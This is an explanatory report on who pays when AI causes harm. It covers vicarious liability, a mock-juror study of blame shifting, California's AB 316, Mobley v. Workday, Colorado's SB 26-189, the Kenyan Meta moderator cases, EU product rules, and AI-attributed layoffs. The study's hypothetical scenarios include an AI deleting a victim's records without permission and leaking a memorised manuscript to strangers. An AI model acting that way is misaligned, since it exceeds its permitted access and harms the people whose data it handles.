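Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. Under the American Law Institute's widely cited summary of the law, the employer owes the employee's entire share, whatever rule applies to the other defendants.

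In 2014 Cleveland Johnson, who was drunk and had no valid licence, drove into Keith Spencer at a Philadelphia crossing and left him with permanent brain damage. The car belonged to a small labour union, which had provided it to Johnson's wife, Tina, for her job there. The jury awarded Spencer almost $13 million.

| | **Share of fault** | **Share of the award** |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleveland Johnson** | 36% | $4.7 million |
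| **Tina Johnson** | 19% | $2.5 million |
| **The union** | 45% | $5.8 million |

The trial judge held the union liable for only its own 45 percent of the fault. On appeal, Judge Panella (2021), in *Spencer, K. v. Johnson C*, ruled that the union was also responsible for the 19 percent assigned to its employee, Tina Johnson. The combined 64 percent was over Pennsylvania's threshold, so the union owed the whole $13 million, including the drunk driver's share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), which represents businesses, urged the court to rehear the case because the decision expanded joint and several liability, but the court declined.

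Vicarious liability protects many people harmed by AI in the course of business. Suppose a bank clerk sends a customer a wrong figure that an AI tool produced, and a jury puts 10 percent of the fault on the customer, 30 on the bank and 60 on the clerk. Even if the jury was too hard on the clerk, the customer can still collect 90 percent of the damages from the bank, because the bank is liable for its employee's share as well as its own. If the bank had used a freelancer instead, the customer would generally have to collect the 60 percent from the freelancer, who may not be able to pay.

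Nguyen and colleagues describe an argument for extending this rule to AI. A firm that replaces the clerk with an AI agent would pay for the agent's errors as it would have paid for the clerk's, so it could not reduce its liability by automating her job. But vicarious liability usually requires the employee to have been careless, and the law doesn't treat software as capable of carelessness. A court could instead ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless. That is easy to judge when the error is a wrong figure in a letter, but much harder when software adjusts thousands of work rates a minute, since no person has ever done that job.

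Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product without anyone having to prove carelessness. The European Union will apply this rule to software, including AI, released on or after 9 December 2026. No American state has enacted such a rule specifically for AI.

### The mock jurors

Real verdict forms don't list the AI system as a party, so they can't show whether jurors blame it or which party that blame falls on instead. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, published in November 2026, with 199 Americans recruited online. Participants first learned to count conduct as fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four stories. In every story, the victim lost $100,000.

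| | **The victim** | **The user** | **The AI system** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fake kidnapping** | Paid a ransom without phoning his wife to check | Cloned her voice and shared the recordings with other fans | Made one of several recordings, possibly not the one the scammer played |
| **Weight-loss plan** | Hid his kidney condition and ignored a warning | Advised a friend to fast | Wrote a diet that was safe without the fasting |
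| **Leaked manuscript** | Emailed his novel as an ordinary file | Uploaded it to get feedback | Memorised passages and gave them to strangers |
| **Data loss** | Ran a shared server without backups or labels | Handed over the password to get his website fixed | Deleted the victim's records without asking |

The "deployer" in these stories is a company that built the AI system and ran it for the public, so it is more like the vendor of a workplace tool than an employer that buys one.

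The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the 100 percent among the other three. Finally, they learned some of the rules for converting fault shares into payments and divided the fault again, with an on-screen calculator showing what each side would pay or receive.

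In the first phase, 69 of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks on both stories (36 percent) put some fault on the AI in at least one. One participant gave it 65 percent of the fault for deleting business data without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35 percent but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to. People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used were hardly more likely to blame the one in the story. Joo's vaccine experiments found a clearer link, but Joo asked about the mind of the AI that caused the trouble.

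Participants blamed the AI in 97 of 389 records, each consisting of one person's answers about one story. When they could no longer blame the AI, they shifted some of the blame to the victim or the user in 73 percent of those 97 records by one measure and 27 percent by another.

### Two measures of blame leakage

Let V₁, U₁ and A be the percentages that a participant gave the victim, the user and the AI in the first phase, and let V₂ and U₂ be the percentages that the participant gave the victim and the user in the second.

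Absolute leakage = (V₂ + U₂) − (V₁ + U₁)

Proportional leakage = (V₂ + U₂) − (V₁ + U₁) × 100 / (100 − A)

The absolute formula assumes that the deployer should bear all of the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee's, so it counts any net increase in the victim's and user's shares as leakage. The proportional formula assumes only that the three remaining parties' shares should stay in the same ratio. When 15 percent of the fault comes off the form, the other shares have to grow for the total to reach 100, and the proportional formula does not count that growth as leakage.

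Three participants (P167, P099 and P033) gave identical first answers about the leaked manuscript, assigning 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Their second answers were quite different.

| | **Victim / deployer / user** | **Absolute leakage** | **Proportional leakage** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P167** | 10 / 55 / 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| **P099** | 12 / 47 / 41 | 8 | About 0 |
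| **P033** | 25 / 30 / 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

P167 assigned the AI's entire share of fault to the deployer. P099 wrote that the people and the company involved should divide it, and scaled up all three of their shares. Whether P099's answer "leaks" depends on whether the company has a special duty to answer for its AI. Nguyen and colleagues take no position on this. They chose scaling as their second benchmark because American courts and legislatures often divide an insolvent defendant's share this way.

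P033's answers are harder to defend on either view. When the AI was no longer on the form, P033 cut the share of the company that had built it from 40 percent to 30 and more than doubled the novelist's share. P033 may simply have had second thoughts about emailing an unprotected file, but nothing in the story had changed.

By the absolute measure, blame leaked to the victim alone in 23 records, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17, compared with 10, 13 and 3 by the proportional measure. Nguyen and colleagues counted an increase as leakage if it was more than one percentage point and more than a tenth of the AI's original share, so the 73 percent includes some small increases.

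The 73 percent figure looks more alarming than it is. It covers only the 97 records in which people blamed the AI. Across all 389 records, absolute leakage occurred in 18 percent and proportional leakage in about 7 percent. About 25 of the 97 records came from the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, in which the deployer had not caused the loss. A participant who refused to move the AI's share of blame to a company whose diet was safe was reasoning well, but the absolute measure may count this as leakage. The experiment also had no comparison group that answered twice without learning anything new, so some of the proportional leakage may be people changing their minds.

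All four stories were imaginary, and none involved an injury at work. The participants all had university degrees, and each decided alone, without hearing from lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors. The experiment is good evidence that some people shift blame from an AI to the person it harmed, but it can't show how often juries do this or would do it to an injured worker.

### What the leak costs

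The next table applies the main rules to the $100,000 loss and the three second answers. In the last four rows the user has no money, and comparative fault governs the victim's own share.

| **What the victim recovers** | **P167 (10/55/35)** | **P099 (12/47/41)** | **P033 (25/30/45)** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contributory negligence** | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Comparative fault, everyone can pay** | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
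| **User can't pay: several liability** | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| **User can't pay: joint and several from 51% fault** | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| **User can't pay: missing share divided by fault** | $84,615 | $79,661 | $54,545 |
| **User can't pay: full joint and several liability** | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |

Dividing the user's missing share by fault means comparing only the deployer's fault with the victim's. In P167, the deployer is 55 percent at fault and the victim 10 percent, so the deployer bears 55/65 of the loss, or 84.6 percent, and pays $84,615 of $100,000. A rule that bars recovery when the victim's own fault reaches 50 percent would not change this result, because none of the three put the victim's fault that high.

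When blame shifts to the victim, she recovers less money under every comparative fault rule. She also loses a great deal when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but nothing if the user can pay. The 51 percent threshold produces the most erratic results. P099 and P167 differ by only eight points on the deployer's share of fault, but that difference puts the deployer below the threshold and costs the victim $43,000.

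The user's inability to pay would matter less in an ordinary workplace. None of the four users was acting for an employer. If the man who uploaded the manuscript had done so as an employee of a publishing house, the publisher would have owed his share, and the victim could have recovered $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000 even under several liability. If he had been a self-employed editor, the victim would have recovered only the lower figures.

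### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone. It bars them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is roughly what participants learned before the second phase.

Few defendants seem to have argued that the AI system itself was responsible for the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which this defence had succeeded. Its main example is from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could claim a discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

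The sponsors wanted to keep companies from spending years litigating whether the AI itself was to blame. In its *Request for Signature*, the Children's Advocacy Institute (2025) compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't shift the blame for a bite to the dog. It also noted that AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so a victim who could blame only the AI would collect nothing.

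The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) stresses that the bill does not impose strict liability, and a victim must still prove her case. Business groups feared that judges would read an early version as excluding any evidence about how the AI behaved. The final text therefore lets defendants offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or company. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, Senate amendments removed the opposition.

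These exceptions are fair, since a firm shouldn't have to pay for harm it didn't cause, but they still allow much of what the ban was meant to stop. Suppose warehouse software speeds up a conveyor and a contractor is hurt. The warehouse can't argue that the software acted by itself. It can argue that nobody could have foreseen the change, even after a thousand hours of testing, which is nearly the same argument. A judge will have to decide whether the warehouse needed to foresee this particular change of speed or only that the software might run the conveyor too fast. The second test is more sensible, as it was for the bag-checking software, which made a predictable number of false accusations.

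The warehouse can also argue that the contractor had stepped over a barrier, and he may have. But AB 316 doesn't specify who should bear the AI's share of the blame when jurors can't assign it to the AI, which leaves them in the same position as P033.

When some of the fault is assigned to a user who can't pay, the victim loses less money in California than under pure several liability, but still loses some. Defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages. A statute quoted in Alexander Law's *Limiting the Application of Proposition 51 in Cases Involving Public Policy* makes each defendant liable for only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If $60,000 of the $100,000 loss were economic and the user had no money, the victim would recover $76,000 with P167's percentages, $71,600 with P099's and $57,000 with P033's.

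### Should a slightly careless firm pay for everyone?

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care and so helps to cause an indivisible harm. Victims would then no longer lose compensation when jurors shift blame from the AI to a user who can't pay. The proposal has precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which generally limit defendants' liability to their own shares of fault but make exceptions for toxic spills. The EU's new product rules also make companies jointly liable when they are liable for the same damage. Colorado, by contrast, divides fault between developers and deployers for some discrimination claims.

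A firm that is only 1 percent at fault could have to pay for all of the harm. If the victim did nothing wrong and the user who bears the other 99 percent of the fault has no money, the firm would owe $100,000 instead of $1,000. The extra $99,000 is out of proportion to the firm's fault, but otherwise the victim would bear that loss, and she is the only one of the three who took proper care. A firm can also insure against such cases and spread the cost over its customers, which an injured contractor can't do.

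The objection is stronger when the victim was careless too. If she is 40 percent at fault, the firm 5 percent and the penniless user 55 percent, joint and several liability makes the firm pay $60,000, although her share of the fault is eight times the firm's. Several liability gives her only $5,000, and she bears the user's whole share. Dividing the missing share by fault gives her $11,111. When the victim is blameless, this compromise gives the same result as joint and several liability, because nobody else can share the loss with the firm. It therefore seems the better rule, since it keeps most of the protection that Nguyen and colleagues want and meets the most reasonable objection to joint and several liability.

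Firms might also fear that jurors would invent a little fault to make a rich defendant pay. The experiment's third phase tested this. In 58 records, participants had found the deployer free of fault and then learned that even 1 percent would make it liable for the full compensation, and they changed their answer in only two. Across all the rules with a threshold, answers crossed it in 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned only rules without a threshold.

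The few participants who moved a share across a threshold never mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10 percent to exactly 51, assuming the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the story didn't say so. Another lowered the victim's share from 50 percent to 49 and repeated the old explanation almost word for word. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the threshold rules together raised the proportion of outcomes favourable to the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6. This estimate is reassuring but not conclusive, because participants didn't know whether anyone in the stories could afford to pay, whereas a real juror can guess that a software company has more money than a freelance editor.

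The proposal would also burden people it isn't aimed at. Nguyen and colleagues accept that it could slow down small AI companies and think stronger incentives to prevent and insure against harm justify this, but they don't estimate the size of either effect. The proposal covers users as well as deployers, so a freelance translator who was 5 percent at fault could owe the full amount if the AI company went bankrupt. Because it is limited to generative AI, it would leave out much of the software that sets work rates or monitors for theft.

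When jurors shift an AI system's share of the blame to the victim, she loses compensation that no rule for dividing damages between defendants can restore. In the experiment, by the absolute measure, participants shifted the AI's blame to the victim alone in almost a quarter of the records in which they had blamed it. Judges might do more to address this by telling jurors, before they assign any percentages, that if a firm was careless in building or deploying an AI system, what the system did as a result counts as part of the firm's conduct. The participants were told only that the AI could not bear fault, but one wrote, unprompted, that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

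## Vendors, subcontractors and the contracts between them

When a court assigns each company a percentage of responsibility, it determines what each owes an injured person, but often not which company finally pays. Companies frequently agree on that in advance in their contract for software or labour, which the injured person has usually never seen.

In 1842, an English court rejected a coach driver's claim against Wright, a contractor who had agreed with the Postmaster General to supply mail coaches and keep them in repair. The driver, Winterbottom, was supplied by another contractor and was lamed when a coach broke down. He lost because Wright had promised the repairs to the Postmaster General and not to him. American courts began to abandon this rule in 1916, when New York's highest court held Buick liable to a driver hurt when a wheel collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer.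 As a result, a worker today can sue a vendor with whom she has no contract.

### What the clauses do

Four kinds of term matter most when a firm buys AI software.

- An **indemnity clause** is a promise by one company to cover the other's losses if an outsider sues.
- A **liability cap** limits what the vendor owes its customer, often to a year's fees.
- A **disclaimer** denies any promise that the software is accurate or suitable for a particular job.
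- A **use restriction** forbids certain uses, such as deciding whom to hire.

None of these normally takes away the rights of someone who didn't sign the contract. Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 for discrimination and puts 60 percent of the fault on the vendor and 40 percent on the employer.

| | **Applicant collects** | **Vendor finally pays** | **Employer or contractor finally pays** |
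|---|---|---|---|
| **No indemnity** | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| **Employer indemnifies vendor** | $100,000 | Nothing | $100,000 |
| **Only a contractor with $20,000 is liable** | $20,000 | Nothing | $20,000 |

The indemnity in the second row costs the applicant nothing, but it weakens the vendor's reason to fix its model. Other indemnities strengthen the reason to prevent harm, such as one that makes the employer pay if it ignored the vendor's instructions and the vendor couldn't have known. The cost then falls on the party that could have prevented the harm. But large vendors tend to write the contracts, and a small employer may have to accept responsibility for a model it can't inspect.

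An indemnity can also undo part of the workers' compensation bargain. If an injured packer sues the vendor and the vendor has to pay her, in many states it can recover that money from her employer, provided the employer agreed to this in writing.

In the third row, the applicant loses $80,000, even though no clause has cancelled her claim, because the companies have arranged their business so that the only one legally responsible has very little money. Outsourcing can have this effect, as can an argument that the company with the money never made the decision or doesn't operate in the country.

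### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and got none of them. Employers use Workday's software to collect and sort applications. Mobley sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

The main American laws against job discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint because it didn't show that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. Mobley then argued that Workday was the employers' agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported him. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* describes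 the commission's view that a vendor may be an agent when an employer relies on the results of a selection procedure the vendor administers.

Lin allowed this theory to go ahead in July 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out her reasoning:

1. The statutes define an "employer" to include any agent of an employer.
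2. Appeal courts elsewhere had held outside companies liable as agents when employers handed them jobs that employers traditionally do, such as hiring.
3. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed it the job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview, and that its software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote.
4. The law is concerned with which job the employer handed over, and it makes no difference whether a person or a program does it.

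Lin relied for the last step on a 1982 case about a benefits company whose use of mortality tables gave men higher pensions than women. The court held the company liable as the employer's agent. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

She also put a hypothetical to Workday's lawyer in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable as an agent, it seems nobody would be.

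The gap is only partial, because the employers in Lin's example could still face a claim of disparate impact, which concerns practices that harm one group more without a good business reason, regardless of intent. A victim of race discrimination can win back pay through such a claim, but not damages for distress or punitive damages. The agency theory also sensibly excludes vendors whose software only applies an employer's own rule, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence, because those vendors haven't taken over the decision.

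Workday objected that the word "agent" in these statutes makes employers liable for what their agents do, but doesn't make the agents themselves liable. It relied on an earlier ruling that individual supervisors can't be sued. Lin replied that the ruling protected people with limited resources who work under an employer's close control, which doesn't describe Workday.

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the complaint is true, so Lin has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In June 2026 she let further claims proceed under California law and federal disability law, including one that the software uses gaps in a person's work history as a sign of illness. Workday says in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions "in California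 or anywhere else."

The dispute in late 2026 is about whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a collective claim for age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments:

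- It is a software vendor that made none of the decisions.
- Two different companies built the three features at issue, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Agency would therefore have to be judged job by job.
- For most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.
- Applicants report rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

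The last point is partly fair, since many of these people might have been rejected without the software. But people who join a lawsuit about rejection will report rejections. A test for discrimination would have to compare how often older and younger applicants got through with the features on and with them off. A serious weakness in the applicants' case is that their own expert didn't analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

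Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, it could still in theory be liable as an agent, but each applicant will have to sue over her own rejections, and few people will pay a lawyer to find out whether a program scored them.

### Colorado divides the fault

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, deals directly with vendors and their customers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences an important decision about someone, including one about her job or pay.

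The law makes both developers and deployers potentially liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide liability between them according to their relative fault. It doesn't assign any new share to the victim. It also doesn't create any new joint and several liability, so an applicant may be unable to collect a bankrupt vendor's share.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Suppose a developer sells software to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, and a customer uses it to choose whom to lay off. The developer isn't liable for discrimination in the layoffs if it did nothing to suggest or support that use. But if its sales staff had advertised the software for layoffs, a contract clause forbidding that use wouldn't protect the developer.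 This seems a good way to treat use restrictions, because it protects developers that actually want customers to follow them.

The law also voids any contract term that indemnifies a developer or deployer against damages for its own part in such discrimination. In the rejected applicant's case, the vendor would have to pay its own $60,000. It could still insure against that loss and enforce an indemnity against a customer who misused the tool, provided it had given the customer the required documents. The ban covers only discrimination, so it doesn't affect an indemnity for a packer's back injury.

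Those documents have to describe the tool's intended uses, its known limits and harmful uses, the kinds of data used to train it, and how to monitor and review it. The deployer's duties are to the worker or applicant:

- It must tell her clearly that it uses such a tool, for which a prominent public notice is enough.
- Within 30 days of a decision against her, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language.
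- If she asks, it must tell her how to correct wrong data and must offer a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The definition of human review is strict. The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision and access to the main evidence, and may not default to the system's recommendation. This resembles the Amsterdam court's test for Uber. The words "commercially reasonable" could weaken the requirement a good deal, because an employer with 20,000 applicants for 50 jobs will say, probably correctly, that it can't reopen every rejection.

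The law replaces one from 2024, whose start legislators had postponed to 30 June 2026.

| | **2024 law** | **SB 26-189** |
|---|---|---|
| **Preventing discrimination** | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| **Checking for risks** | Most deployers must run a risk programme and assess impacts every year | No such duty, but firms must keep records for three years |
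| **After a decision against someone** | Main reasons for the decision, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible | Description of the decision and the tool's role, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| **Fault between companies** | Not addressed | Divided by relative fault, with indemnities void |
| **Enforcement of these duties** | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

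Businesses had complained that the 2024 law would burden small firms with paperwork and drive AI companies out of the state. Governor Jared Polis shared some of these worries when he signed it, and noted that it targeted discriminatory results even if unintended. Worker and consumer advocates valued the duty of care because it required firms to look for bias before anyone complained. A bill in August 2025 would have made developers and deployers jointly liable. Advocates supported it because an applicant can't tell whose error led to her rejection. Technology companies objected that they would have to pay for their customers' misconduct, and legislators delayed the law instead.

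The 2026 law gives the companies most of what they wanted, but the ban on indemnities is a gain for their opponents. The loss of the yearly assessments matters more for workers than the rule on dividing fault. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs evidence of how the tool treats other people, and a description of her own rejection won't provide it. Consumer Reports had complained that the 2024 law let firms withhold information as a trade secret. The 2026 law also allows this, but the firm must tell the applicant that it is withholding something.

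Several of the workers in earlier cases might get nothing from the law. It covers jobs that create an employment relationship, so it probably excludes self-employed drivers. It also exempts routine scheduling and workflow management unless they materially affect something like eligibility or pay, so it would exclude much of the software that sets a packer's pace. Technology for fraud prevention is exempt too, and an employer might argue that this includes software that watches for stolen cookies. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for enforcement, assuming it would need 40 percent of one extra employee's time. Workers can't sue over a missing notice, although they keep their existing right to sue for discrimination.

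### Meta, Sama and the moderators in Nairobi

The Kenyan cases concern people who review the worst of what Facebook users post. Facebook's parent company, Meta, uses software to find and remove such posts, but it also needs people to judge them, and their decisions help train the software. In Nairobi, these people worked for Sama, an outsourcing company. The dispute raises the question of who is responsible for the workers behind an automated service, even though no algorithm injured them in the way a faulty robot might.

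Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook content, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* summarises his claims, which include human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and inadequate mental health support. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also reports the allegation that misleading advertisements drew people into the job without warning them what it involved. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing".

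In January 2023 Meta decided to end moderation at Sama's centre, a decision that eliminated more than 200 jobs. More than 180 moderators sued that March over what they called a sham redundancy. They also alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire people from Sama. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had examined 144 of the moderators and diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. The diagnoses were evidence for the moderators' side and had no comparison group, so a court will need to test them. Still, years of watching killings and child abuse very likely did some harm.

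Meta's defence is that it never employed the moderators. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), in Kenya's Court of Appeal, its lawyer argued that the moderators had written contracts with Sama, which accepted full responsibility as their employer. The lawyer also said that Meta's companies, which are registered in Delaware and Ireland, had no real or virtual presence in Kenya. Sama's acceptance of responsibility helps Meta, because if the court agrees that Sama alone is responsible, the moderators can collect only what Sama can pay.

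The moderators reply that Meta benefited from their work and controlled parts of it, as Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) report in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*. They worked on Meta's own software. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, also argued that Meta does business in Kenya, where it has millions of users and pays a tax on digital services. The evidence of control is more relevant to whether Meta should answer for the working conditions, because a company can earn advertising money in a country without deciding how long moderators there watch violent videos.

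The Kenyan courts have gone through the dispute in stages.

| **Date** | **Ruling** |
|---|---|
| **February 2023** | A labour judge refuses to remove Meta from Motaung's case |
| **April 2023** | Another judge refuses to remove it from the redundancy case |
| **June 2023** | A third judge treats Meta as the "true employer" and orders it to provide medical and psychological care |
| **December 2023** | After mediation fails, the court refuses to hold Meta in contempt |
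| **September 2024** | The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's appeals on jurisdiction |

The "true employer" ruling did not settle the main question, though people sometimes cite it as if it had. The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports that the appeal judges also set aside the June 2023 orders on working conditions, because the judge had made final orders at a preliminary stage. The February 2023 ruling was narrow too. The passage that the Court of Appeal quotes from it is based on giving Motaung a fair chance to serve his papers on Meta abroad, although Nothias thinks Meta's extensive operations in Kenya persuaded the judge.

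The moderators have therefore won very little beyond the right to a hearing in Kenya. According to TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya*, the appeal judges said the unfair dismissal dispute itself was still undecided. The Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* also puts their claim at $1.6 billion, which would be more than $8 million each. Nothias reports a demand of that size in another case, in which two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Facebook of spreading hatred during the Tigray war, so the press may have confused the two.

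In the Ethiopian case, Meta argued that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to be heard in American courts. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court refused to strike the case out because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the case began. By Meta's account, Sama stopped the moderation work about three months later. If the work had ended before the case began, the Ethiopians would have lost that argument for suing in Kenya.

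By November 2026 the moderators had spent more than four years in court, counting from Motaung's claim. Nothias quotes Mutemi's complaint that the companies used mediation to buy time. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) describes a further suit against Meta and Sama. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, called for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports its argument that the present system leaves workers to pursue the contractor.

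Gathimba accuses Kenya's government of effectively siding with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. The government has a reason to be cautious, since those jobs matter to the people who hold them. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing another Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). But a contractor that has to lay off so many workers when one client leaves may also be unable to pay a large judgment alone.

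Outsourcing hasn't always kept Meta from paying. In 2020 Facebook, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to a $52 million settlement with American moderators, who also worked for contractors. They could at least sue in the country where Facebook is based.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to ensure that people injured by a defective product always have someone they can sue. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, including software that runs on a remote server, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business.

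Liability is strict, but the injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative or, if there is neither, the company that stored and shipped the product. If she can't identify any of these, she can sue a distributor that fails to name its supplier. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer, and so does one that makes a product for its own use. A warehouse operator that writes its own software could therefore be liable as the manufacturer.

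Three of the rules suit software especially well. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise from its later updates or from its failure to supply security updates. A court can order it to disclose evidence, and must presume the product defective if it doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the harm, the court must presume whatever the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It also has defences, for example that the scientific knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may limit that one.

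No contract can exclude or limit this liability to the injured person, but the directive lets companies divide the cost among themselves. For example, a robot maker can agree not to reclaim its losses from the small firm that supplied its software. A person hurt by the robot can still claim full compensation from either company.

The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover lost income by itself, or discrimination, so an applicant rejected by a biased program has no claim under it. A packer could claim if software made a robot swerve into her. If software set a fast pace exactly as the warehouse asked, she would have to show that the product was unsafe by design, and the vendor would probably reply that the warehouse chose the setting.

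In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover some of these cases. It would have helped people suing a developer or deployer for carelessness under national law. A court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and could sometimes have presumed that the company's fault caused the AI's output. For example, suppose an employer feeds old staff records into a hiring system, against the system's instructions for use, and the system rejects an applicant. If she proved the employer's fault and the rejection, and it was reasonably likely that the records had influenced the result, the court could have presumed that they had.

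| **Harm** | **Product Liability Directive** | **Withdrawn AI Liability Directive** |
|---|---|---|
| **Defective software makes a robot hit a packer** | Claim against the manufacturer without proof of carelessness | Help in proving a claim against a careless developer or deployer |
| **Hiring software rejects an applicant because of her race** | No claim | Help in proving a claim under national law |
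| **A false fraud alert costs a courier a month's income** | No claim | Help only if national law allows a claim outside her contract |

The last row reflects that the proposal applied only to claims that didn't rest on a contract. This limit would have mattered at work because many disputes between workers and their employers are based on a contract.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Business groups had argued that the new product rules and the AI Act were enough. Consumer groups had thought the proposal was too weak because it generally left the injured person to prove fault. Its disclosure rule would still have helped rejected job applicants. They can use data protection law to ask how a program treated them, but will find it much harder to learn how it treated other applicants.

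## Layoffs and data centres: costs borne by people outside the decision

Most people in the cases so far could accuse a company of breaking a rule. A claims handler whose employer replaces her with software usually can't, and neither can a family whose electricity bill rises because data centres use so much power. The company's decision was lawful, and the dispute is over who should bear the cost.

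### Counting the layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

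AI's share grew partly because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts total announced cuts for those eleven months at 692,510, down from 1,170,821 a year earlier. If the other cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 11 percent. The count also includes planned cuts that employers never carry out. American employers typically lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month, so a year of cuts blamed on AI comes to less than 1 percent of a year's layoffs and discharges.

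The trend is upward, though. Employers blamed AI for 28 percent of November's cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that insurers and makers of consumer products had joined technology companies in citing AI.

### Are employers telling the truth?

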